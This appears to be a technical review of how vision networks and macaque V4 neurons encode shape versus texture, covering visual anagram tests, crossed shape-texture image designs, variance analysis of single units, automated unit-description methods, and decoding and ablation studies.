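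The same caution applies to the experiment with six silhouettes, in which VGG-19 handled rearranged parts but failed when the outlines had saw-tooth edges. The edges disrupted local contours, but they also prompted answers such as "poodle" and "curly-coated retriever", presumably because they looked like curly fur. Rearranging the parts also had some effect, since the average probability of the correct label was 2.3 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The experiment is good evidence that local contours dominate, but it doesn't support Baker and colleagues' stronger conclusion that such networks don't represent global shape at all.

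A simpler case shows how a network can give correct shape answers using only local features. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers trained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to tell squares from circles. When shown squares whose sides were made of small curved pieces, the networks classified them as circles. They classified circles made of small corners as squares. Someone who tested the networks only on ordinary squares and circles would have concluded that they had learned the two shapes.

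### Visual anagrams

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* introduces a test in which local features can't give the answer so easily. A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. One arrangement shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A diffusion model makes the pair as follows:

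1. The program starts with random noise and chooses two animals and a rearrangement of a four-by-four grid.
2. The model predicts which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf.
3. The program rearranges the pieces, and the model predicts which noise to remove to make the result look more like an elephant.
4. The program returns the second prediction to the original order, combines it with the first and removes that noise.
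5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the picture is clear.

The test has 72 pairs and nine animal classes. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both answers correct / all pairs

"Configural" refers to the arrangement of the parts. Random guessing would get both pictures in a pair right about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9). A network that only added up evidence from inside the pieces would give both pictures the same answer, so it could never get a pair right.

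| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | – | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

DINOv2 solved 44 of the 72 pairs and the ViT trained on labels solved 17, a difference much too large to be chance. DINOv2 is also more accurate on ordinary photographs, which could explain part of the difference. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is a better comparison because it has the same size and patch width as the ViT trained on labels and slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. It solved 56 pairs, compared with the ViT's 17, so good performance on ImageNet doesn't require much sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. The comparison doesn't show whether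 SigLIP's advantage came from its captions or from its larger and more varied training set.

Some of the low scores may have causes other than a complete lack of global shape information. The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, and a network trained only on photographs may recognise them poorly. Requiring two correct answers for each pair magnifies this problem. If a network recognised each picture independently with a probability of 49%, it would solve only 24% of the pairs.

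ResNet-50's 12 pairs are evidence that it is somewhat sensitive to arrangement. However, it could have used contours that form where two pieces meet, without combining information from the whole animal. The BagNets' near-chance scores make this unlikely for contours up to 33 pixels long, but ResNet-50 could still have used longer ones.

The researchers tested the role of long-range information in DINOv2 by restricting its attention. In one condition, each image patch could attend only to patches up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only to patches further away than that. The class token, which supplies the final label, could still attend to everything. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide and most of the anagram pieces are 64 pixels wide, so two steps usually reach no further than the next piece.

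Limiting attention to short range in the middle layers greatly reduced the configural shape score. Removing only the short-range connections made little or no difference. Both conditions interfere with the network's normal operation, so interference alone can't explain the loss. The ViT trained on labels depended less on long-range attention. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same 86 models, adds that high-scoring models preserve information about position into their deeper layers, where other information about each patch increasingly reflects its surroundings.

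The test also supports part of Kayyam's reply. Training on stylised images, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest activations all raised the shape-bias score, but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. The two scores correlated at 0.64 across all 86 models, but a high shape-bias score is not good evidence that a network uses global shape.

### Which findings conflict

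The same ResNet-50 can prefer texture, as Geirhos and colleagues found, and rely on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues report, because preferring a cue is different from relying on it. The two findings may also overlap, since some of the 2018 textures contained local shape, such as bottle necks.

Burgert and colleagues' findings do conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, since both groups ask which cue convolutional networks need more in ordinary photographs. They disagree mainly about small features. Both studies found that ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when the overall layout changes (83% after the coarse shuffle and 72% after grid distortion). No alteration in either study removes one cue and spares the other at the scale of a beak or a patch of fur. To settle the question, researchers could run all the alterations on the same trained networks and use several kinds of image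 features to match the alterations' strength. They would also need a way to remove surface patterns without erasing thin contours.

Kayyam and Hermann's group disagree about the cause of texture bias, and the visual anagram results don't fully support either side. SigLIP and the ViT trained on labels have nearly the same architecture but score 78% and 24%, so training makes a large difference, at least for transformers. But the highest-scoring models are all transformers trained without labels or with captions. Training a convolutional network on the same data and with the same objective as SigLIP would be a fairer test of whether convolution itself limits the use of global shape.

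## Testing a single unit with shape and texture varied separately

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually start with the images that activate it most. If the top images for one channel of ResNet-50 all show cats, the obvious description is "responds to cats". But cats in photographs have a cat's shape and a cat's fur together, so these images can't show which of the two the unit needs. Combining the shape of one animal with the texture of another can, because each explanation predicts different activations:

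| Image | Unit follows cat shape | Unit follows cat fur | Unit needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, cat fur | high | high | high |
| Cat shape, elephant skin | high | low | low |
| Elephant shape, cat fur | low | high | low |
| Elephant shape, elephant skin | low | low | low |

If either cue is enough, the unit will be active for the first three images.

The network's shape-bias score doesn't predict which of these columns a given unit will match. Suppose a network has only two units. One has an activation of 3 for any cat shape and counts towards "cat", and the other has an activation of 4 for elephant skin and counts towards "elephant". The network labels every cat with elephant skin "elephant", so its shape-bias score on these images is 0%, although one of its two units responds only to shape. If further training halved the weight of the elephant-skin unit, the label would change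 to "cat" and the score to 100%, but neither unit's activations would change.

### Building a crossed image set

The test needs a crossed image set, in which every chosen shape appears with every chosen texture. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write down the description of the unit and the activations it predicts.
2. Choose the shape and texture in the description, and others that should leave the unit inactive.
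3. Collect several photographs of each, leaving out the images that suggested the description.
4. Combine every object photograph with every texture photograph.
5. Record the unit's activation for each combined image.
6. Average the activations for each pairing of a shape with a texture, which forms one cell of a table.
7. Split the variation between cells into parts due to shape, texture and the interaction of the two.

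Three shapes and three textures, with five photographs of each, give 15 × 15 = 225 images, or 25 for each combination of shape and texture. The original 1,280 cue-conflict images are a poor substitute because they cover all 256 pairings of classes but only a sixth of the possible pairings of photographs. The cat with elephant skin and the cat with a clock texture may therefore be different cats in different poses, and a unit could respond differently to them for that reason alone.

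A channel's activation is a map, so Step 5 requires choosing whether to summarise it by its maximum or its mean. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the map has seven by seven positions for a 224-pixel image. Suppose that a cat's ear gives an activation of 8 at one position and 0 at the other 48, while fur gives 2 everywhere. Taking the maximum gives 8 for the ear and 2 for the fur, while taking the mean gives 0.16 for the ear and 2 for the fur. Style transfer spreads texture over the whole image, so the mean will tend to make units look more responsive to texture than the maximum does.

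ResNet-50 averages each of these maps before it computes the class scores, so the mean is the better guide to what the unit contributes to the label. The maximum is more useful for checking whether the unit's preferred pattern appears anywhere in the image. A researcher should choose one before seeing the results, or report both.

Published tests of this kind on a single named unit of an image classifier appear to be very rare. Researchers have used crossed image sets, which pair each shape or content with several textures or styles, to study whole layers or groups of units. Islam and colleagues gave each photograph the same five textures and added up correlations over a layer. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, used a set in which each image has 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style, and looked for groups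 or combinations of units that carry content or style.

Conversely, *Beyond Pixels* (2025) tests a specific unit but leaves out texture. It studies unit 521 in a model of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. The researchers rotated a 3D object and moved the light around it, changing one at a time. This shows how the unit responds to each property near one starting point, but not whether its preferred lighting would change if the object faced another way.

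The closest published example of the full design is a study of real neurons. In *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4*, Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019) recorded 101 neurons in two monkeys and tested 43 of them with ten textures inside each of three shapes. They suggested that future work examine how convolutional networks jointly encode shape and texture.

### Splitting the variation

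Here are the average activations of an invented unit, A, for three shapes and three textures:

| Shape | Cat fur | Elephant skin | Brick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Elephant | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The split is a standard two-way analysis of variance. Each part is a sum of squares:

shape part = number of textures × Σ (shape average − overall average)²

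texture part = number of shapes × Σ (texture average − overall average)²

interaction part = Σ (cell − its shape average − its texture average + overall average)²

For unit A, the shape part is 3 × (3² + 2² + 1²) = 42 and the texture part is 3 × (0² + 1² + 1²) = 6. The interaction part is 0, because changing the texture has the same effect whatever the shape. For example, elephant skin always adds 1 compared with cat fur. The total is 48, so shape accounts for 87.5% of the variation and texture for 12.5%.

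This unit responds mainly to cat shape. It also responds slightly more to elephant skin than to cat fur, so the cat with elephant skin activates it more than the ordinary-looking cat does.

Unit B has an activation of 9 for the cat shape with cat fur and 0 in the other eight cells, so it activates only when both cues are present. Its average is 3 for the cat shape and 0 for the other shapes, and also 3 for cat fur and 0 for the other textures. Someone who saw only one set of averages would wrongly conclude that a single cue is enough to activate the unit. The shape and texture parts are 18 each, and the interaction part is 36, which gives shares of 25%, 25% and 50%.

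A large interaction shows that the effect of one cue depends on the other, but it doesn't show how. In a two-by-two set with only the cat and the elephant, a unit that responds only to both cues together has the activations 9, 0, 0 and 0, and a unit that responds to either cue has 9, 9, 9 and 0. For both units, shape, texture and interaction each account for exactly a third of the variation. The cell averages distinguish the two units, so researchers should publish them along with the shares.

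The shares also depend on which images the researcher chooses. Three very different shapes and three similar kinds of fur will give almost any unit a large shape share. Unit A's share of 87.5% therefore describes its responses to this particular set of images.

### Why each cell needs several images

If each cell holds one image, the 9 in unit B's table might be due to something other than the combination of cat shape and cat fur, such as a bell that the cat wears only in that photograph. Such an effect ends up in the interaction part because the shape and texture averages can't account for a single unusual cell.

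Unit B's shares of 25% for shape, 25% for texture and 50% for interaction are exactly what nine random numbers would give on average, so the shares alone cannot show whether its activations are random. The average split is 25/25/50 because three shapes allow two independent differences, three textures allow two more, and the other four of the table's eight belong to the interaction.

Several images per cell make it possible to compare the interaction with the variation inside the cells. With s shapes, t textures and n images per cell, the usual comparison is

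F = [n × interaction part / ((s − 1)(t − 1))] / variance within cells

The interaction part comes from the cell averages, as before. If unit B's averages came from five images per cell, the numerator of F would be 5 × 36 / 4 = 45. F would be about 11 with a variance of 4 within cells, and about 1.1 with a variance of 40. Without a real interaction, F is usually near 1 and exceeds 2.6 only about one time in twenty. So the same table of averages could be good evidence of an interaction or no evidence, depending on the variance within cells.

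The F test assumes that the images are independent and that the unit's responses have about equal spread in every cell. Images in a crossed set are not independent, because the same cat photograph appears with every texture. Units that are often at zero have unequal spread across cells. Resampling whole photographs, as for the interval around a shape-bias score, avoids both problems.

A network normally gives the same activation every time it processes the same image, so repeating the image adds no information. Neurons' responses vary between presentations, and Kim, Bair and Pasupathy analysed only neurons recorded for at least six presentations of each stimulus. Repetition shows how reliable a neuron's response to one picture is, but not whether the neuron would respond the same way to a picture of another cat.

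### Errors and their controls

A large shape share doesn't show that a unit responds to global shape, even in a well-designed table. A unit can respond to a global shape only if the shape fits inside its receptive field, and a cat that fills the image is too big for the receptive fields in VGG-19's layer conv5_1. A unit there may still have a large shape share because it responds to a pointed ear, which appears in every image in the cat's row, whatever the texture.

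If a unit responds only to a cat's ear, the ear alone would activate it about as much as the whole cat does. The control is to shrink the object until it fits inside the unit's receptive field, then apply the texture, so that the fur doesn't shrink with it. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy scaled every shape to lie within the neuron's estimated receptive field. If the object doesn't fit at any sensible size, the test can support only a claim about local shape. Islam and colleagues estimated 276 shape dimensions even for BagNets whose receptive fields are 9 pixels wide, compared with 349 for ResNet-50. The BagNet estimate was probably this high because short contours still matched when they changed only the texture of a photograph.

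Varying the pose also helps avoid mistaking a unit's response to an edge at one place in the frame for a response to the animal shown. A unit that keeps its preference for cats when the cat sits, walks and turns is more likely to be responding to something about cats. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage than V4, with shape, texture and pose varied independently. The neurons responded reliably to both shape and texture, though texture was easier to read from their activity.

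The texture in an image can bring colour and contours with it, such as the grey of elephant skin or the necks of bottles. If colour accounts for the texture share, that share will fall sharply when the images are all grey. Brightness and contrast need matching too. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy gave their shapes and textures the same average brightness but did not match local contrast, which they acknowledge may have influenced their texture results. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* addresses this problem by comparing responses to textures at several levels of contrast.

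To check whether a unit is responding to contours in the texture photographs, a researcher can rotate the photographs or cut them into pieces too small to hold a whole bottle neck. A response that disappears after the cutting probably came from local shape. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy showed each texture patch at four orientations so that they would not mistake a neuron that responded to a particular edge for one that responded to the texture.

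Style transfer also leaves artefacts, and its textures are derived from the features of a VGG network. Restyling an object with its own class's texture measures the effect of this processing. Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 for a photograph of a cat, 3 for the same cat restyled with cat fur, and 3 for the cat restyled with elephant skin. Comparing the photograph with the elephant-skinned cat would suggest that the unit's response depends on fur. The cat restyled with cat fur shows that the whole drop came from the processing. The 80 images in the original set that pair a class with itself could serve as this control for the set's 16 classes.

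Some units hardly respond to any of the edited images. Their shares can still look convincing, because shares don't depend on the overall size of the activations. If every number in unit A's table were a hundred times smaller, shape would still account for 87.5%.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, found a case like this in a "digital twin" of V4, a network trained to predict recorded brain activity from images. The model gives one response for each small patch of cortex, or about 100 neurons. One patch scored −0.78 on an index from −1 to 1, indicating a strong preference for flat over solid-looking objects. But its responses to these plainly shaded objects were only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for its preferred natural photographs. The researchers warn that such images may not establish a genuine preference.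 Comparing every cell of the shape-texture grid with the unit's activations on ordinary photographs would reveal this problem. If no cell comes close, the result should count as inconclusive.

A unit can also respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and car wheels. A crossed set built around cats could capture the response to cats correctly but miss the wheels, or mix the two responses in a table that fits neither. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check for this by taking a unit's 20 top images, cropping each to the region that activates the unit most, and grouping the crops by similarity. Each group then gets its own description. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to classify, from highlighted regions, whether the unit responds to one feature or several unrelated ones.

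Both methods can miss a weaker trigger. If a unit's activation is 10 for cats and 6 for wheels, the top 20 images may all show cats. Sampling some images with moderate activations would help, although Ji and colleagues argue that low activations can lead to ambiguous descriptions.

The most awkward error is a description at the wrong level of detail. Neuron 39 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, according to Ji and colleagues. Saying that it responds to cats isn't exactly false. A crossed set might even seem to confirm that the unit follows cat shape, because style transfer often preserves the contours of the eyes under every texture. But the description would fail on a black silhouette of a cat or a cat with its eyes shut. To find the right level, researchers have to test parts as well as whole objects, for instance by covering the eyes or putting a cat's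 eyes on a dog.

Descriptions of a unit can also differ in whether they name an object or a texture. One labelling method described neuron 37 in a ViT as "Dog", while the method of Ji and colleagues gave "Short Dense Coat". In a crossed set, "Dog" predicts high activations across the row of dog shapes, while "Short Dense Coat" predicts them down the column for that texture.

### What the V4 indices measure

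Before using the crossed set, Kim, Bair and Pasupathy tested all 101 neurons with 225 shapes and 168 textures shown separately. They compared the spread of each neuron's responses to the two kinds of image:

spread ratio = standard deviation over shapes / standard deviation over textures

A neuron with a high ratio distinguishes between shapes more than between textures. The ratio was above 1.5 for 44 neurons, below about 0.66 for 15 and in between for 42, so the neurons form a continuum with more of them towards the shape end. When the researchers shuffled the shape and texture responses, the range of ratios became at least five times narrower. The original range is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or to the difference in the number of images, which the shuffling preserved.

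The ratio is unstable when the spread over textures is near zero. Neuron 8 had a spread of 0.22 over shapes and 0.02 over textures, for a ratio of 11. If the second figure were 0.01, the ratio would double to 22, although the neuron would hardly have changed. Bian and colleagues therefore used a bounded version:

spread index = (shape spread − texture spread) / (shape spread + texture spread)

It runs from −1 to 1. For neuron 8 it is 0.83, and it would rise only to 0.91 if the texture spread halved. The same researchers also computed an index from average responses:

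texture preference index = (texture average − shape average) / (texture average + shape average)

The average and the spread of a unit's activations can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for every texture, and activations between 0 and 2 for different shapes, with an average of 1. Its texture preference index is 0.67, but its activation is the same for every texture, so all of its selectivity is for shape. In the V4 model, the two indices mostly matched on which patches of cortex favoured shape and which favoured texture, with a correlation of 0.83 between their maps.

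*Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* uses d′, the difference between the average responses to two kinds of image, divided by the spread of those responses. For natural-looking textures compared with noise, d′ averaged 0.50 in V4, 0.15 in the earlier area V2 and about zero in V1, which is earlier still. d′ accounts for the neuron's variability but compares only two kinds of image at a time.

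All of these indices can miss a response to a combination of shape and texture. Neuron 8 seemed to respond only to shape when the two were tested in separate images, because changing the texture inside a plain circle had no apparent effect. In the crossed set, it responded more strongly to fine textures, but only inside its preferred shape.

*Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images* (Lieber, 2025) describes image sets that change gradually between objects and textures. These sets can show how close to one end an image must be before the neuron responds. But testing whether the neuron needs both cues or responds to either one requires all four combinations (both cues, shape only, texture only and neither), which a series that trades one cue for the other can't provide.

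For the 43 neurons that saw the crossed set, Kim, Bair and Pasupathy computed the share of variance due to shape and to texture, as in the worked examples. The shape shares are probably too high compared with the texture shares. For each neuron, the researchers chose one shape that had drawn a strong response and another that had drawn a weak one, so a consistent neuron was bound to show a large difference between them, whereas all the neurons saw the same ten textures. For an image network, choosing the shapes and textures in the same way would avoid this imbalance.

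They also tested whether the two cues act independently, by predicting a neuron's response to each shape-texture combination from its average responses to that shape and that texture. The product of the two averages had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the measured responses, or about 81% of the variance. The product usually predicted the responses better than the sum did, with a median correlation of 0.91 versus 0.86. They concluded that tuning for shape and texture is "largely separable".

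"Separable" has a special meaning here, as the two invented units show:

| Unit | Interaction share | Correlation with the sum | Correlation with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| B | 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The product predicts unit B perfectly, because 3 × 3 gives 9 in one cell and multiplying by an average of 0 gives 0 in all the others. Unit B is therefore completely separable by this measure, although it responds only when both cues are present and half of its variation is interaction. These results are compatible because a product means that the preferred texture is the same for every shape, while the analysis of variance tests whether a change of texture adds the same amount for every shape. A researcher needs the cell averages as well as the claim of separability to tell whether the unit responds to cat shape without cat fur.

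A preference measured with one kind of image may also not hold for another. When Bian and colleagues replaced plainly shaded objects with objects that had photographic textures, 787 of the 3,048 patches in their model switched between preferring solid-looking objects and preferring flat ones. Many of these patches probably had only a weak preference to begin with. But because about a quarter of the patches switched, one set of images isn't enough to establish what a patch prefers, and the same is likely true of units in a network.

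### Checking descriptions with generated images

Style transfer needs photographs that contain the right shape and texture. An image generator needs only a written description, so it can test almost any claim about a unit. The method of Ji and colleagues, which they call SIEVE, works as follows:

1. It measures the unit's activation on a large set of photographs and finds the threshold that only the top 1% exceed.
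2. It groups the unit's top images and uses CLIP to find the phrases that fit each group best.
3. It gives each phrase to a text-to-image model, which produces a set of new pictures.
4. It counts how many of the new pictures push the unit above the threshold.

The result is the activation rate:

activation rate = generated images above the threshold / all generated images

CLIP produced two candidate labels for neuron 162 in a ResNet-18, "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat". Their activation rates were 26% and 98%, respectively, so the researchers accepted the coat label and treated the beard label as a likely mistake. But 26% is still about 26 times the rate expected for ordinary photographs, which suggests that small round beards share something with the unit's real trigger, possibly curliness.

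SIEVE's descriptions of ResNet-50 units had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods in the comparison. Part of this lead comes from SIEVE's verification step, which drops descriptions whose rate is below the initial average and then recomputes the average for the rest. The 86% therefore applies to the units and phrases that were kept, not to a typical unit in the layer. Without the verification step, SIEVE reached 73%, still a clear improvement over CLIP-Dissect.

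A description can also fail because of the generator. SIEVE's average rate was 75% for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images and 84% for one trained on photographs of places. The generated pictures differed from real aerial views in perspective and texture. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the generator can produce at least some pictures that activate the unit strongly.

High rates are also ambiguous because image models give objects their usual shapes and textures. A picture of a "curly dense coat" is likely to show a poodle, so a rate of 98% doesn't show whether the unit would respond to the coat without the dog. A picture of a cat also contains cat fur. To separate the cues, the prompts would have to combine each shape with each texture: a curly-coated dog, a smooth bronze dog, a teapot covered in curly hair and a smooth bronze teapot. The unusual pictures would then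 need checking, since an image model may add dog features, such as ears, to the teapot.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, also predict what should suppress a neuron. They ran 1.2 million photographs through a digital twin of 205 neurons in V4 and 438 in V1. For each neuron, they used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to compare captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating photographs and generate hypotheses about what excites and suppresses it. They then used an image generator to depict both, and adjusted the position, size and angle of each picture to suit the neuron's receptive field, which prevents some of the failures caused by a badly placed shape.

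The pictures meant to excite V4 neurons drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. The suppressing pictures drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. In V1, the suppressing pictures worked for only 56% of neurons, perhaps because the relevant patterns are too simple or fine to describe in words. The twin predicted all of these responses, and nobody showed the pictures to a monkey, so the results also depend on how accurately the twin predicts responses to generated images.

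Pictures that suppress a neuron make the test stricter, but they don't isolate a cue. If the exciting picture shows a furry animal and the suppressing one a smooth wall, they differ in shape, texture and much else. Editing one picture gives a closer comparison. MAIA, an automated agent built on a multimodal AI model, can propose an explanation of a unit, generate or edit images to test it, and revise the explanation based on the activations. Editing a picture of a cat to give it an elephant's skin would fill a second cell of the table and leave most of the picture unchanged, provided that the editor did not also alter the cat's outline.

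*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces a successor called SAIA, which checks its own conclusions. SAIA tests a model's score for a class, but the method would also work for the activation of a single unit. For a model that detects teddy bears, SAIA first concluded that educational settings raised the score. To test this, a separate language model wrote prompts for two sets of pictures, teddy bears in such settings and teddy bears elsewhere. The scores of the two sets didn't differ as expected, and the highest-scoring pictures showed a child interacting with the bear. SAIA then narrowed its explanation to "child interaction".

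Both sets contain teddy bears, so they cover only two of the four combinations of child and bear. A unit that responded to children with or without a bear would pass the same test as one that responded only to the two together. Two more sets, one with a child but no bear and one with neither, would distinguish these units.

The researchers also built 130 models that respond to known features, which would be useful for checking a crossed test before applying it to a real unit. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for some attribute, such as the object's material, and lowers its score when the attribute is missing. Suppose such a model gives 10 for a wooden vase, 5 for a vase of any other material and 0 for everything else. In a two-by-two set of a vase and a ball, each in wood and in metal, the object should account for 82% of the variation in score, the material for 9% and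 the interaction for 9%. If the measured shares are far from these, the fault lies in the images or the detectors, and the same images would be a poor basis for describing a unit whose preferred features are unknown.

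## What units and groups of units have been found to carry

Most evidence on where networks encode shape and texture comes from whole layers or large groups of units rather than single units. Researchers have trained new classifiers on a layer's activations, compared activations across pairs of images, and set groups of units to zero to see what the network can no longer do.

### Reading shape from inner layers

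A decoding experiment keeps a trained network fixed and trains a simple new classifier on the activations of one of its layers. If the classifier can identify the shape in images it wasn't trained on, the layer encodes shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann and her co-authors used the 1,200 original images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They trained one linear classifier to predict the shape class and another to predict the texture class. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

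| Source of the answer | Shape correct | Texture correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on AlexNet's convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet's own label | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| Classifier on ResNet-50's last stage | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50's own label | 15.7% | 44.9% |

AlexNet's labels matched texture more often than shape, although shape was easier to decode than texture from its convolutional layers. In the later fully connected layers, shape became harder to decode and texture easier. Shape decoding accuracy also fell in ResNet-50 when the network averaged each channel's map into one number. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the final layers remove shape information. Some loss in ResNet-50 is unsurprising, because averaging reduces 100,352 activations to 2,048 and discards the positions of the features.

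The shape accuracies are probably higher than they would be for objects the classifier had never seen. For each test, the researchers held out one object photograph and one texture photograph per class. The test images made up 40% of the set, which is the share that contains at least one held-out photograph. About three-quarters of them would then pair a new texture with an object photograph from the training images, while only about a sixth would contain a familiar texture photograph, so the comparison favours shape. Recognising a familiar outline under a new texture still requires some information about shape.

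Decoding shows that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it, because the new classifier learns its own weights for the activations and the network's later layers may give the same activations little or no weight. Hermann and colleagues also ran a test that didn't require learning new weights. For each image, they found the five others with the most similar activations, leaving out those made from the same photographs. In the second-to-last layer of one ResNet-50, these neighbours indicated the texture class for 60.5% of the images and the shape class for 4.3%. Shape therefore contributed little to the overall similarity of the activations in that layer.

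Saha and colleagues give a clearer example from outside vision models. They trained ten small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy signal. A single direction in activation space (a weighted sum of the units) predicted 77% of the variation in the motion signal, but setting that direction to zero changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks needed motion information, but it was spread over more directions. Removing a learned set of 15 directions lowered accuracy by about 39 points on motion and less than 4 on colour.

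A classifier can also succeed by using something that only accompanies the property of interest. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests for this in 25 vision transformers. The researchers trained linear classifiers to decide whether each patch of a photograph belonged to the main object or the background, then replaced the textures at random and retested the same classifiers. For several networks, accuracy did not fall, which is good evidence that the classifiers were using shape. Accuracy fell more for most of the networks trained to recognise objects.

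In the early layers, by contrast, the classifiers did better than simple baselines on photographs but performed at about chance on the controlled images. A test on photographs alone would have wrongly suggested that these layers separate objects from backgrounds by shape. The researchers add that their method doesn't show how the information affects what a network can do at a higher level.

### Estimating how many dimensions encode each cue

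Islam and colleagues obtained their estimates of shape and texture dimensions without training a classifier. In full, the procedure was as follows:

1. They chose photographs with a single object from a collection called PASCAL VOC 2012 and gave each one the same five textures, using AdaIN.
2. They formed shape pairs from the same photograph with two different textures, and texture pairs from photographs of different categories with the same texture.
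3. For each unit, they calculated the correlation between its activations for the first and second images in many pairs.
4. They added up the correlations over the layer, separately for shape pairs and texture pairs.
5. They converted the two totals into shares of the layer's dimensions.

If zᵃ and zᵇ are a unit's activations for the two images in a pair, the correlation is

ρ = Cov(zᵃ, zᵇ) / √(Var(zᵃ) × Var(zᵇ))

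A unit that responds to a cat's outline should have similar activations for the same cat with two different textures, and therefore a high correlation across shape pairs. The researchers justify using correlation by its link to mutual information, which measures how much one activation reveals about the other. If each activation follows a normal distribution,

mutual information ≥ −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

This minimum is 0 for a correlation of 0, 0.22 for 0.6 and 0.83 for 0.9. It is exact when the two activations are jointly normal. Activations that can't be negative and are often zero don't fit this assumption well, so the bound is only a rough guide.

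The conversion into shares comes from *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, in which Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) used it for another purpose. They trained a second network to translate activations into separate groups of numbers, one for each concept, and needed to decide how large each group should be. For a layer with N units, and a total correlation s for each concept,

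dimensions for a concept = N × exp(s) / sum of exp(s) over all concepts

This formula is a softmax, and its sum includes a remainder for everything else, with a fixed score of N, the highest possible total. Exactly as written, the formula can't have produced the published figures. For ResNet-50, both totals would have to be within about 1 of the maximum of 2,048, so nearly every unit would correlate almost perfectly across both kinds of pair. The researchers presumably rescaled the totals first.

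If the rescaled scores are 1 for shape, 2 for texture and 3 for the remainder, the softmax assigns 184 of 2,048 dimensions to shape and 501 to texture. If the shape score fell to 0, shape would still get 71 dimensions, and texture would rise to 531 although its score had not changed.

The totals also explain why the figures don't count individual units: a hundred units with a correlation of 1 add as much as a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, and one unit can add to both totals. For ResNet-50's last stage, Islam and colleagues report:

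| Training images | Shape | Texture | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 376 | 640 | 1,032 |

Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers, which Islam and colleagues acknowledge depend on their settings. Network dissection, which labels units one at a time by comparing their activations with marked regions of images, found 499 texture units in the same ResNet-50 instead of 692. The remainder hardly changed after training on stylised images, so the fall in texture isn't just a side effect of the rise in shape. The units' activations became more similar across shape pairs and less similar across texture pairs.

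Stylised training changed the shape and texture shares almost only in the last two of ResNet-50's five stages. In the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the shape share fell from 21.7% after the last convolutional layer to 18.0% just before the output, while the texture share rose from 23.8% to 30.6%. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet by decoding. The two groups used different images and methods, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that AlexNet's fully connected layers favour texture.

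A layer with a larger shape share did not necessarily encode a better outline of the object. Islam and colleagues trained a small read-out network on ResNet-50's last stage to mark which pixels belonged to objects. They scored it by intersection over union, which is the area where the marked and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. On ordinary photographs, the score was 79.8% for the ImageNet-trained network, 76.4% for the one trained on stylised images and 58.0% for an untrained one. On stylised photographs, the network trained on stylised images scored 60.3% and the ImageNet-trained one 45.7%.

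### Removing shape and texture units

To test whether particular units mattered, Islam and colleagues ranked the units in the last stage by how much information they shared across shape pairs, and again across texture pairs. They set the top units on each list to zero and left the trained read-out network unchanged. As a control, they did the same with some of the remaining units. The table gives intersection over union for semantic segmentation, in which the read-out network assigns a category to every pixel.

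| Units set to zero | ImageNet-trained network | Network trained on stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 300 shape units | 38.0% | 25.8% |
| 300 texture units | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| 300 units from the remainder | 40.0% | 30.1% |

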